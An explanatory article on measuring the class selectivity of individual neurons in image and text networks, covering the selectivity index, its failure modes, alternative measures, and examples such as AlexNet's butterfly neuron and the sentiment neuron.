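# Class selectivity of individual neurons as an interpretability tool: what it is and why it became popular

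## What class selectivity is

The class selectivity of a neuron in an artificial neural network is how much its response differs between classes of input, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A neuron that outputs large values for cats and values near zero for everything else is highly class-selective, while one that outputs roughly the same value for every picture has almost no class selectivity. Researchers use the concept in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Meta AI (2020) illustrated it for a general audience with a neuron that activates only for images of cats. The concept is appealing because it is very tempting to call such a neuron the "cat" part of the network.

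### Neurons, layers and feature maps

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, and each number in the new list is the output of one neuron (many papers write "unit"). The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. Image networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

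Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy case in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so its activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, which is negative, so its activation is 0. Class selectivity describes a neuron's activations, which change with each input, and not its weights, which stay fixed after training.

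Most research on class selectivity used convolutional networks. According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before another design, the transformer, took over. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. In that source's example, the picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and the filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the 75 numbers under the filter by the filter's 75 weights, adds the products and adds a constant. Sliding the filter over the whole picture produces a 28 by 28 grid of results, one per position. After the ReLU is applied, the grid is called a feature map or channel. A layer with six filters produces six feature maps.

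Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid, while others use it for the filter and its entire feature map. The selectivity literature mostly follows the second usage, with good reason, because every number in the map comes from applying the same weights at a different place in the picture.

### From a picture to a prediction

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard arrangement for images. The image passes through several convolutional layers, some of which also shrink their feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. A few fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. The last layer has one output per category, and the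 softmax function turns those outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the category with the highest probability.

To train the network, researchers show it labeled pictures, measure how little probability it gave to the right label, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Zeiler and Fergus did this with 1.3 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories, going through the whole set 70 times. The labels apply directly only to the last layer. Nobody assigns a category to a neuron in the middle of the network, so if one responds mainly to cats, that response developed during training.

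A class is a labelled category of inputs whose boundaries are set by people. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures used in many selectivity experiments, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The CIFAR-10 test set, which researchers hold back from training, has exactly 1,000 pictures of each class.

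Classes can also be categories other than objects in pictures. A network that reads product reviews might have the classes "positive" and "negative", and *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applies class selectivity to classes of sound in an audio model.

### The selectivity index

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe selectivity as the variability of a neuron's responses across classes of data. One can turn that into a number in many ways. A common choice is the selectivity index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from similar indices in neuroscience. For one neuron in a convolutional network, the computation goes like this:

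1. Run every labelled picture in the test set through the trained network, and record the neuron's feature map after the nonlinearity.
2. Average each feature map over all its positions, which gives one number per picture. If a map had only four positions, with activations 0, 1, 5 and 2, the number would be 2.0. Where in the picture the response occurred no longer matters after this step.
3. Average these numbers over all the pictures of one class, and repeat for every class. The results are the neuron's class-conditional mean activations. For CIFAR-10 there are ten of them, each an average over 1,000 pictures.
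4. Compare the largest of these means with the average of all the others:

SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max + ε)

Here μmax is the neuron's largest class-conditional mean activation, and the class it comes from is the neuron's preferred class. The term μ−max is the neuron's mean activation across all the other classes, and ε is a tiny positive constant.

Suppose a network distinguishes four classes, and one neuron has a mean activation of 2.0 for cat, 0.6 for dog, 0.2 for car and 0.2 for ship. Cat is the preferred class, so μmax is 2.0. The average of the other three means is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.33. The difference between these two values is about 1.67 and their sum is about 2.33, so the index is 1.67 / 2.33, or about 0.71. The table compares this neuron with three other invented ones.

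| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | μmax | μ−max | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cat | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Slight lean to cat | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| No preference | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cat only | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by the sum makes the index a relative measure. If every activation of the first neuron were ten times larger, its index would still be 0.71, so one can compare neurons whose activations differ greatly in scale. Ignoring ε, a neuron's average response to its preferred class is (1 + SI) / (1 − SI) times its average response to the other classes. This ratio is 1.5 for an index of 0.2, 3 for an index of 0.5, and about 6 for the cat neuron's index of 0.71.

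An index of 0 requires the neuron's average response to be the same for every class, though it may still respond very differently to individual pictures within a class. For an index of 1, μ−max must be zero. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, this happens only if the neuron outputs zero at every position of every picture outside its preferred class.

The 0-to-1 range depends on activations never being negative, so selectivity is measured after the nonlinearity. With a μmax of 1.0 and a μ−max of −0.5, for example, the formula would give 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. When Leavitt and Morcos tried a variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through, they first subtracted the minimum activation so that the lowest value became zero.

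The ε term handles dead neurons, which output zero for every input. Both means are then zero, so without ε the formula would divide zero by zero. With ε, the index is 0. The original 2018 formula has no ε, although Morcos and colleagues also gave dead feature maps an index of 0. Leavitt and Morcos set ε to 10⁻⁷, and Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Neither value noticeably changes the index of a neuron with ordinary activations. But a neuron that responds equally to everything and one that responds to nothing both score 0, so anyone counting unselective neurons has to separate the two.

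Morcos and colleagues call the index an imperfect measure of the information in a neuron, and other researchers prefer other formulas. The class-by-class averages have stayed in use longer than any one formula for combining them. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still takes the mean activation of each CIFAR-10 filter for each class, then applies a formula based on entropy, which measures how evenly the response is spread over the classes.

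### One number for a whole network

Researchers often want to compare whole networks, which can have thousands of neurons. To get a single value for a network, Leavitt and Morcos average the class selectivity index over the neurons in each layer, then average the layer means.

The order of averaging matters because deeper layers usually have more neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, the first layers have 64 feature maps each and the last ones have 512. If a network had just two layers of those sizes, with mean indices of 0.1 and 0.4, averaging all 576 neurons together would give 0.37, which is close to the larger layer's mean. Averaging by layer first would give 0.25, because each layer would count equally.

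The calculation excludes the output layer. Each neuron in that layer is trained to give a high value for one class and low values for the rest, so in a working classifier these neurons are class-selective by definition. Including them would raise the score without revealing anything about what the earlier layers learned.

The measured values are lower than talk of "cat neurons" might suggest. For standard convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way, Leavitt and Morcos report a mean index of 0.22 for ResNet20 and 0.35 for a version of VGG16, both on CIFAR-10, so the network's design makes a difference. They also found a mean of 0.35 for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A neuron with an index of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average, and one with an index of 0.35 about twice as strongly. A network with a mean in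 this range can still contain some very selective neurons among many that are barely selective.

### Class selectivity and feature selectivity

Neurons respond to many properties of an input besides its labelled class, such as a texture or the angle of an edge. Feature selectivity is the broader term for a neuron's preference for any property of the input, labelled or not. Morcos and colleagues point out that one can regard a class as a highly abstract feature, which would make class selectivity a special case of feature selectivity. They measured only class selectivity and left open whether their results apply to other features.

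A neuron can be strongly selective for a feature but barely selective for any class. Li and colleagues note that the filters in the first layer of a convolutional network often become detectors for edges at a particular angle. Suppose a neuron responds to vertical edges and hardly at all to horizontal ones. Vertical edges appear in pictures of cats, dogs, cars and ships alike, so its class means might be something like 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, which gives a selectivity index of about 0.06. Someone who looked only at the index would miss that the neuron responds to a specific feature.

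In a dog-face neuron, selectivity for a class and selectivity for a feature nearly coincide. Zeiler and Fergus found one in the fourth layer of their network by taking the nine strongest activations of each feature map and projecting them back onto the pixels responsible. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that they believe detects dog heads in any pose. If "dog" is one of the labels, a neuron like this will probably have a high selectivity index. But because it responds to dog faces, a photograph of a dog from behind may belong to the class and produce little response. The index also depends on the choice of labels. ImageNet sorts dogs into breeds, such as Pomeranian and Labrador retriever, so none of its labels matches "dog face". On a test set containing only vehicles, the index could not detect the neuron's preference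 for dogs.

Even in the deeper layers, some features are shared by several classes. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map in their network's fifth layer whose most strongly activating images seemed to have little in common. Projecting the map's activations back to the input pixels showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

Earlier layers tend to respond to simple features and later layers to classes. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity rises with depth in both their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) report that the early-to-middle layers of vision transformers gain neurons selective for edge angles over training, while the deeper layers lose this selectivity and shift toward the meaning of the picture. The two studies used different architectures and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single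 curve, but both are consistent with this tendency.

### What a neuron responds to and what it does

The selectivity index is calculated entirely from activations. It describes which inputs go with a strong response, but does not by itself show how the rest of the network uses that response. Later layers might rely on it heavily or hardly at all.

An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus illustrates the gap, although it concerned single pictures and not class averages. They moved a grey square across a picture and recorded, at each position, the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For a picture of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. For a picture of a car, the feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability fell most when the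 square covered the wheel.

Meta AI compares studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust to understand what propels it. The exhaust varies with the car's speed but does not move the car. Finding out whether a network relies on a selective neuron requires an intervention, for example ablation, which means switching the neuron off and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Morcos and colleagues did this and found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

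## What the selectivity index misses, and how other measures differ

The selectivity index reduces each neuron to two averages, so neurons that behave very differently can get the same score. A few hypothetical neurons show how this happens. Most other published measures fix at least one of the resulting problems.

### Neurons that respond to several classes

A neuron in a network with ten equally common classes might output 1 for every picture in five of them and 0 for every picture in the other five. Any of the five active classes can serve as the preferred one, so μmax is 1. Four of the nine remaining classes also have a mean of 1, so μ−max is 4/9, or 0.44. The index is 0.56 / 1.44, or 0.38, which looks like a mild preference even though the neuron separates the two halves perfectly.

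With many classes, the index errs in the opposite direction. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Then μ−max is 119/999, or 0.12, and the index is 0.88 / 1.12, or 0.79. The index makes this neuron look almost class-selective, even though its output is the same for a Pomeranian and a Labrador.

A neuron that is equally active for k of C classes and silent for the rest has a selectivity index of (C − k) / (C + k − 2). For two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is 0.998, so even a score very close to 1 does not show that a neuron has a single preferred class.

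Near-ties of this kind occur in real networks. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, studied AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet classifier. They computed the index for each neuron's preferred class and for the class with the second-highest mean. In the last hidden layer, the two scores averaged 0.848 and 0.831. One neuron there scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. The most common class among the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly was orangutans, with 14 pictures.

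### Rare responses, offsets and negative values

Suppose a class has 1,000 pictures, and a neuron outputs 5 for ten of them. It outputs 0 for the other 990 and for every picture in every other class. Its mean for the preferred class is 0.05 and μ−max is 0, so the index is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. A neuron that fired for all 1,000 pictures and no others would get the same score, but the first neuron, used as a detector of the class, would miss 99% of its pictures.

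The index also changes if all of a neuron's activations shift by the same amount. The "mostly cat" neuron with class means of 2.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an index of 0.71. Adding 1 to every activation gives means of 3.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2. The difference between μmax and μ−max is still 1.67, but their sum rises from 2.33 to 4.33, so the index falls to 0.38. This shift need not affect the network's output, because the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its own constant term. Gale and colleagues constructed a more extreme example with an index of 0.06, in which every picture of one class activates the neuron more strongly than any picture of the other classes, but only by a small margin on top of a high baseline.

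Negative activations can push the index above 1, and they can also make its denominator zero. Suppose a network sorts reviews into positive and negative, and one neuron's mean activation is +0.6 for positive reviews and −0.6 for negative ones. The numerator is 1.2 and the denominator is zero, so the index is undefined. Adding an ε of 10⁻⁷ to the denominator would give a score of 12 million.

### Spread and sampling noise

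The selectivity index uses only average activations, so it doesn't measure how much individual responses vary. Two neurons can both have a mean of 1.0 for cats and 0.5 for everything else, which gives both an index of 0.33. Suppose the first outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 for nearly every cat and between 0.4 and 0.6 for nearly every other picture. A threshold of 0.75 then separates cats from the rest almost perfectly. The second neuron's activations range from 0 to 3 for both groups, and no threshold works well.

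Noise also raises the index, because μmax is the largest of many class averages, and chance pushes the largest one up. Suppose a neuron has no class preference, and its activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten classes of 1,000 pictures each, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, its largest class mean will be around 1.05 and its index around 0.03. The ImageNet validation set, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) used in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, has 1,000 classes of 50 pictures each. On that set, the same neuron's largest class mean will be around 1.46 and its index around 0.19.

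The index is more misleading for neurons that are silent for most pictures. If a neuron has no class preference and the standard deviation of its activation is three times the mean, the same rough calculation, which treats the class means as normally distributed, gives an index of about 0.4.

### Measures built on class averages

The smallest repair is to stop reporting only the highest-scoring class. Zhou and colleagues compute the index separately for each class k:

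select(k) = (μk − μ−k) / (μk + μ−k)

μk is the neuron's mean activation for class k, and μ−k is its mean activation for all other classes. The neuron that is active for five of ten classes now has five scores of 0.38 and five of −1, which clearly shows the split. The dog neuron has 120 scores of 0.79, which shows that it doesn't detect just one breed. But when Zhou and colleagues need a single number per neuron, they take the largest of these scores, which is the same as the original index.

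They also use a measure they call class correlation, which is the correlation, over a set of pictures, between a neuron's activation and the probability the network gives to a class. Adding a constant to the activations doesn't change it, and it works with negative activations. But it depends on the network's predictions, so a neuron can correlate strongly with a class that the network often gets wrong.

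For activations that can be negative, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, put absolute values in the denominator:

(μmax − μ) / (|μmax| + |μ| + ε)

In this version μ is the mean over all classes, including the preferred one. They used it on versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Some of CLIP's layers output negative numbers. The review neuron with means of +0.6 and −0.6 now scores 1, and no neuron can score above 1. However, the score is essentially 1 whenever μmax is positive and μ is negative, even if the two means are only +0.01 and −0.01. Including the preferred class in μ also lowers scores when there are few classes. The "mostly cat" neuron gets 0.45 instead of 0.71. With 1,000 classes the difference is negligible.

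Dividing by the spread solves more of the problems. In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle (2022) measures how well a neuron separates a subclass, such as orchids, from the rest of a broader class, such as flowers:

(μA − μB) / (σA + σB)

A is the subclass, B is the rest of the broader class, and σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's values within each group. The same formula can compare a class with all other classes. If the standard deviations are 0.05 for the consistent cat neuron and 1 for the erratic one, their scores are 5 and 0.25. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's values changes neither the numerator nor the standard deviations, so Carbonnelle could apply the measure to the values before the ReLU, which are often negative.

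Some evidence suggests that this score captures something useful about a network. Carbonnelle trained networks with many settings on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, without showing them the subclass labels. Networks with higher scores tended to do better on new pictures, even when the score used only the best neuron for each subclass (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings).

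### Mutual information

Mutual information is how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, usually measured in bits. With ten equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Whether or not the neuron that is active for five classes fires, five candidates remain, and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. So this neuron carries exactly 1 bit of information about the class.

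With ten equally common classes, a neuron that fires for every picture of five classes and for nothing else carries 1 bit of information about the class. A neuron that fires for every picture of one class and for nothing else carries only 0.47 bits, because it is silent for most pictures, which leaves nine possible classes. The selectivity index ranks the second neuron higher, giving it 1 and the first 0.38.

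This can change the conclusion of an experiment. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each neuron's nonlinearity during training. Batch normalization lowered the class selectivity of the feature maps but raised their mutual information with class. The neurons carried more information about class, spread over several classes instead of concentrated on one.

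Mutual information handles all the hard cases above, but it doesn't identify the classes that a neuron responds to. Because activations are continuous, calculating it also requires estimating their distribution, for example by sorting them into bins. With few pictures per class, the resulting estimate of mutual information tends to be too high.

### Measures based on the top pictures

Other measures use only a neuron's top-activating examples instead of the averages. One of them, precision, goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes develop neurons that detect objects. As Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Zhou's team took the 60 pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and asked people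 what the responsible part of each picture showed. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the precision was 50/60, or 0.83. The team called any neuron with a precision above 0.75 an object detector.

The version with human raters handles the dog neuron well because people can answer "dog". Gale and colleagues replaced the raters with the dataset's labels and defined precision as the largest share of the top pictures that belonged to a single class. The dog neuron then has very low precision, which is right if the goal is to measure class selectivity. Both versions ignore lower-ranked pictures.

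Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count how many classes appear among the top pictures. They take up to N = 100 pictures and weight each by its activation relative to the neuron's maximum. M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight. The index is

(N − M) / (N − 1)

The index is 1 if all 100 pictures come from one class (M = 1), 0 if they come from 100 different classes, and 60/99, or 0.61, if they come from 40. The method also lists the M classes, so a reader can see whether they have something in common.

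Rafegas and colleagues applied this to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. They found almost no class selectivity in the first two layers, although they mention a digital-clock neuron in the second. In the third layer, about 5% of the neurons were quite class-selective, and a few scored close to 1. By the fifth layer, more than half scored above 0.6, and for 20% of the neurons the top 100 pictures came from fewer than 20 classes. The share of colour-selective neurons, which they measured separately, fell by contrast from 40% in the first layer and 30% in the second to around 20% in the deeper layers.

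These figures depend on how M is defined. In their experiments, Rafegas and colleagues required the M classes to account for all of the weight, so a single stray picture can add a class to M. A neuron with 61 ladybugs and 39 pictures from 39 other classes among its top 100 gets the same 0.61 as one whose top pictures are spread evenly over 40 classes. The index also needs a dataset with many classes. On CIFAR-10, M can never exceed 10, so even a neuron with no preference would score at least 0.91.

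The table applies these measures to the invented neurons. For the two measures based on top pictures, it assumes that those pictures are drawn at random from the classes that activate the neuron.

| Measure | Active for 5 of 10 classes | Active for 120 of 1,000 classes | Active for 1% of one class in ten | Effect of adding 1 to every activation | Means of +0.6 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
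| Selectivity index | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1 | Falls | Breaks down |
| Index with absolute values | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.82 | Falls | 1 |
| Separation divided by spread | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | None | Works |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.003 bits | None | Works |
| Precision by label, top 60 | About 0.3 | About 0.05 | Up to 1 | None | Works |
| Classes among the top 100 | 0.96 | About 0.3 | 1 | Little or none | Works |

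### Whether common measures overstate selectivity

In both papers, Gale and colleagues argued that precision and the selectivity index make neurons in image networks look far more selective than they are. They ran the ImageNet training images through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers.

The strictest standard they used is localist selectivity, which a neuron meets if every picture of one class activates it more strongly than every picture of any other class. Some of the same researchers had earlier found such neurons in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once, but there were none in the hidden layers of AlexNet.

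Gale and colleagues then tried a graded version called top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than any picture from outside the class. It averaged below 0.25% in all three layers, while mean precision was between 9.6% and 15.4% and the mean selectivity index was 0.49, 0.84 and 0.85. The highest top-class selectivity in the hidden layers was only 8%, for a neuron that responded to Monarch butterflies, even though that neuron had a precision of 97% and an index of 0.90.

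Another butterfly neuron, number 1199 in layer fc6, had an index of 0.92, which makes it a Monarch detector by the 0.75 criterion. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 pictures has a hit rate of about 5%. Seventy-two Monarchs produced an activation of exactly zero, though some of those pictures show the butterfly clearly.

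Lowering the threshold lets through more Monarch butterfly pictures, but also more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise using informedness, which is the share of Monarch pictures that pass the threshold minus the share of other pictures that pass. The neuron's best informedness was 0.82 out of a possible 1. At that threshold, more than 99% of the pictures that passed were not Monarchs. The lowest such figure among all the neurons they examined was 96%.

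Much of this poor result comes from how rare Monarchs are, since they make up fewer than two in every thousand pictures. If only 1% of the other pictures passed the threshold, that would still be about 7,200 pictures, nearly six times the number of Monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other pictures passed, so the neuron does separate Monarchs from most other things, but it can't reliably identify one on its own.

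Top-class selectivity is a harsh standard for a similar reason. The neurons in AlexNet's output layer, each trained to respond to one class, averaged only about 5% on it before the softmax. The goldfinch neuron scored 8.4%, even though nearly all goldfinches activated it more than most other pictures did. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that this measure is too narrow and that localist selectivity is too strict, and they called for better measures. The low scores they reported for hidden neurons rule out perfect detectors, but many of those neurons could still be useful partial detectors.

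The disagreement between the measures is harder to dismiss. The hidden neuron with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 11%, and another with an index of 0.93 had a precision of 1%. Across all the neurons, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38. Gale and colleagues attribute much of this to the many zero activations, which strongly affect the averages but don't change which pictures activate a neuron most. The fc6 butterfly neuron, for instance, had zero activation for nearly 600,000 pictures.

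Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualization, generating pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron. They showed people panels of 100 such pictures and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, but for fewer than 5% of the neurons in the two hidden layers tested. For one neuron in the last convolutional layer, people answered "dogs" and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". People's answers never matched the class picked out by the selectivity index in that layer, but only about 11 neurons there had an agreed interpretation.

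To see whether AlexNet was unusual, Gale and colleagues tested neurons in the later networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose neurons that another method, Network Dissection, had labelled as bus detectors because their activations overlapped with the image regions that showed buses. The test used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which belonged to one of three bus classes. On average, the best VGG-16 neuron responded about ten times as strongly to buses as to other pictures. It was activated by 99% of the buses but also by 49% of the other pictures, and only 53 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were buses. The top-rated neuron in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses in its top 100. Some pictures with other labels may well contain a bus, which would make these neurons look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain the GoogLeNet result.

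Gale and colleagues concede that the definition of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest, as a possible minimum, that at some threshold the neuron should respond to most pictures of the object and most of the pictures it responds to should show the object. None of the hidden neurons they examined came close to meeting both conditions. They also suspect that the selectivity index's flaws might explain why Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective neurons mattered no more than others.

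### Four measures of face selectivity

*Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) made a similar comparison for a single category, faces. It applied four criteria from neuroscience to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first was a face selectivity index above 0.3, meaning a response about twice as strong for faces as for other things. The second was a d-prime (the difference between means divided by the spread) above 0.65. The other two were statistical tests, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and a set of t-tests comparing faces with each of the other categories.

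When every position in a feature map counted as a separate unit, the face selectivity index flagged up to 20% of the units as face-selective, while the other three criteria flagged at most 3%. When each feature map was reduced to one number, as in most of the selectivity literature, d-prime flagged the most, up to 35%. Taking the average of each map produced fewer face-selective maps than taking its maximum.

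The choice of measure also affected the trend with depth. Only the face selectivity index rose clearly from early to late layers. The general finding that selectivity increases with depth therefore deserves some caution, although Rafegas and colleagues and Gale and colleagues saw an increase with several quite different measures.

Lado and Dobs then compared the four rankings of feature maps with a ranking based on how much disabling each map damaged the network. The face selectivity index agreed best, but the correlation was only 0.29. They also took the same number of maps chosen by each criterion and trained a simple classifier on the maps' activations to tell 100 people apart. Its accuracy was about the same whichever criterion had picked the maps. So the measures can differ on which neurons are the most selective and still pick out groups that carry similar information. The study covers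 one category and mainly one network, and repeating it on others would be useful.

### What to ask when a paper calls a neuron selective

- Which measure did the researchers use, and where did they set the threshold? In AlexNet's last hidden layer, Gale and colleagues found 1,487 neurons with a selectivity index above 0.9 and 14 with a precision above 0.9.
- How does the neuron score for its second and third classes? If the scores are nearly equal, the neuron may respond to something that the classes share, or to several unrelated things.
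- How does it respond to ordinary members of the class? A grid of the top pictures can't answer this. A plot of every activation, with the class marked in a different colour, can.
- What score would chance produce? Shuffling the labels and recomputing the measure gives a baseline. So does choosing the preferred class on half of the pictures and calculating the score on the other half. An untrained network is another useful comparison, since, as Lado and Dobs note, studies have found category-selective units in those too.
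- Which pictures went into the calculation? Gale and colleagues kept only the ones that AlexNet had classified correctly, which probably makes its neurons look more reliable than they would on a full dataset.
- How did the researchers turn a feature map into one number? Morcos and colleagues averaged over the map and Carbonnelle took its maximum. A neuron that responds strongly to a small object in one corner will look much weaker under averaging.

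## The sentiment neuron and other selective neurons in text models

In 2017, researchers found the best-known selective neuron in a text model, in a network that predicted product reviews one character at a time. The neuron responded to sentiment (whether a review was favourable or unfavourable), although the network was trained without sentiment labels. The network was a kind of LSTM (long short-term memory network), and researchers had already found neurons with recognisable functions in smaller LSTMs.

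### How an LSTM carries information forward

An LSTM takes in a text one piece at a time, here one character, and passes two lists of numbers from each step to the next. One list is the memory, and each number in it is a memory cell. The other is the hidden state, which the network uses to predict the next character and to compute the next update. For every memory cell, the network combines the current character with the previous hidden state to get a proposed change g, between −1 and 1, and three gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the cell's old value survives, the input gate i sets how much of the proposed change is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state:

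c_new = f · c_old + i · g

h = o · tanh(c_new)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

These rules let a cell hold a value for a long time. Suppose a cell is at 0 outside quotation marks. At an opening mark, an input gate of 1 and a proposed change of 1 raise it to 1. A forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 then keep it there until the closing mark, where a forget gate of 0 resets it to 0. The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 between the marks. At 0.99, only a tenth of the value would be left after 230 characters.

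Researchers treat each memory cell as a neuron. Its value can be negative, so the selectivity index doesn't work on it.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in source code from the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters). The networks had one to three layers, and the largest single-layer LSTM had 512 cells.

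To see what a cell did, they coloured each character of a text by the cell's value, from red for −1 to blue for +1. Some of the patterns were easy to read. One cell had a high value at the start of each line and declined slowly until the next line break, so its value indicated the position within the line. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on source code, some cells switched on inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and one rose with the depth of indentation.

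The quotation cell stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training traced errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then work on longer ones.

Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interesting function that a person could recognise, and a large share did nothing interpretable. The published examples were therefore selected from a small minority of cells.

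The networks did use long-range information of this kind. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from statistics about the 20 before it. The LSTM had a clear advantage on line breaks, which came about every 70 characters in the novel, and on brackets in the code. For closing braces, its advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, and it grew for distances up to about 60. But the researchers didn't switch any cells off, so their results can't show whether the network predicts a closing quotation mark using the quotation cell or other cells that hold the same information.

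### Finding the sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described their result as a scaled-up example of what Karpathy and colleagues had seen. They used a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this LSTM variant, the rule for updating the state depends on the current input character. They trained it to predict each next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which totaled 38 billion bytes (a byte is one character of ordinary English text). One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

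Radford and colleagues then tested what the network had learned. They fed it each review, took the value of every memory cell after the last byte, and applied tanh. This turned each review into 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these numbers, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the review is positive. This step did use sentiment labels, but it left the language model unchanged.

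The classifier had an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

classification error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every nonzero weight adds to the penalty, so training sets a weight to exactly zero unless its unit improves the predictions enough to outweigh what it adds. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the resulting classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

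Radford and colleagues plotted this unit's final values for reviews from IMDB, a film website. The histogram had two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that the one unit held almost all of the sentiment information that the model retained.

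This test is more demanding than looking at top-activating examples because it counts every review. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so an accuracy of 92.30% corresponds to an informedness of about 0.85, only slightly higher than the 0.82 that Gale and colleagues measured for AlexNet's Monarch butterfly neuron. The sentiment neuron works much better as a detector because positive and negative reviews are equally common, while Monarchs are rare.

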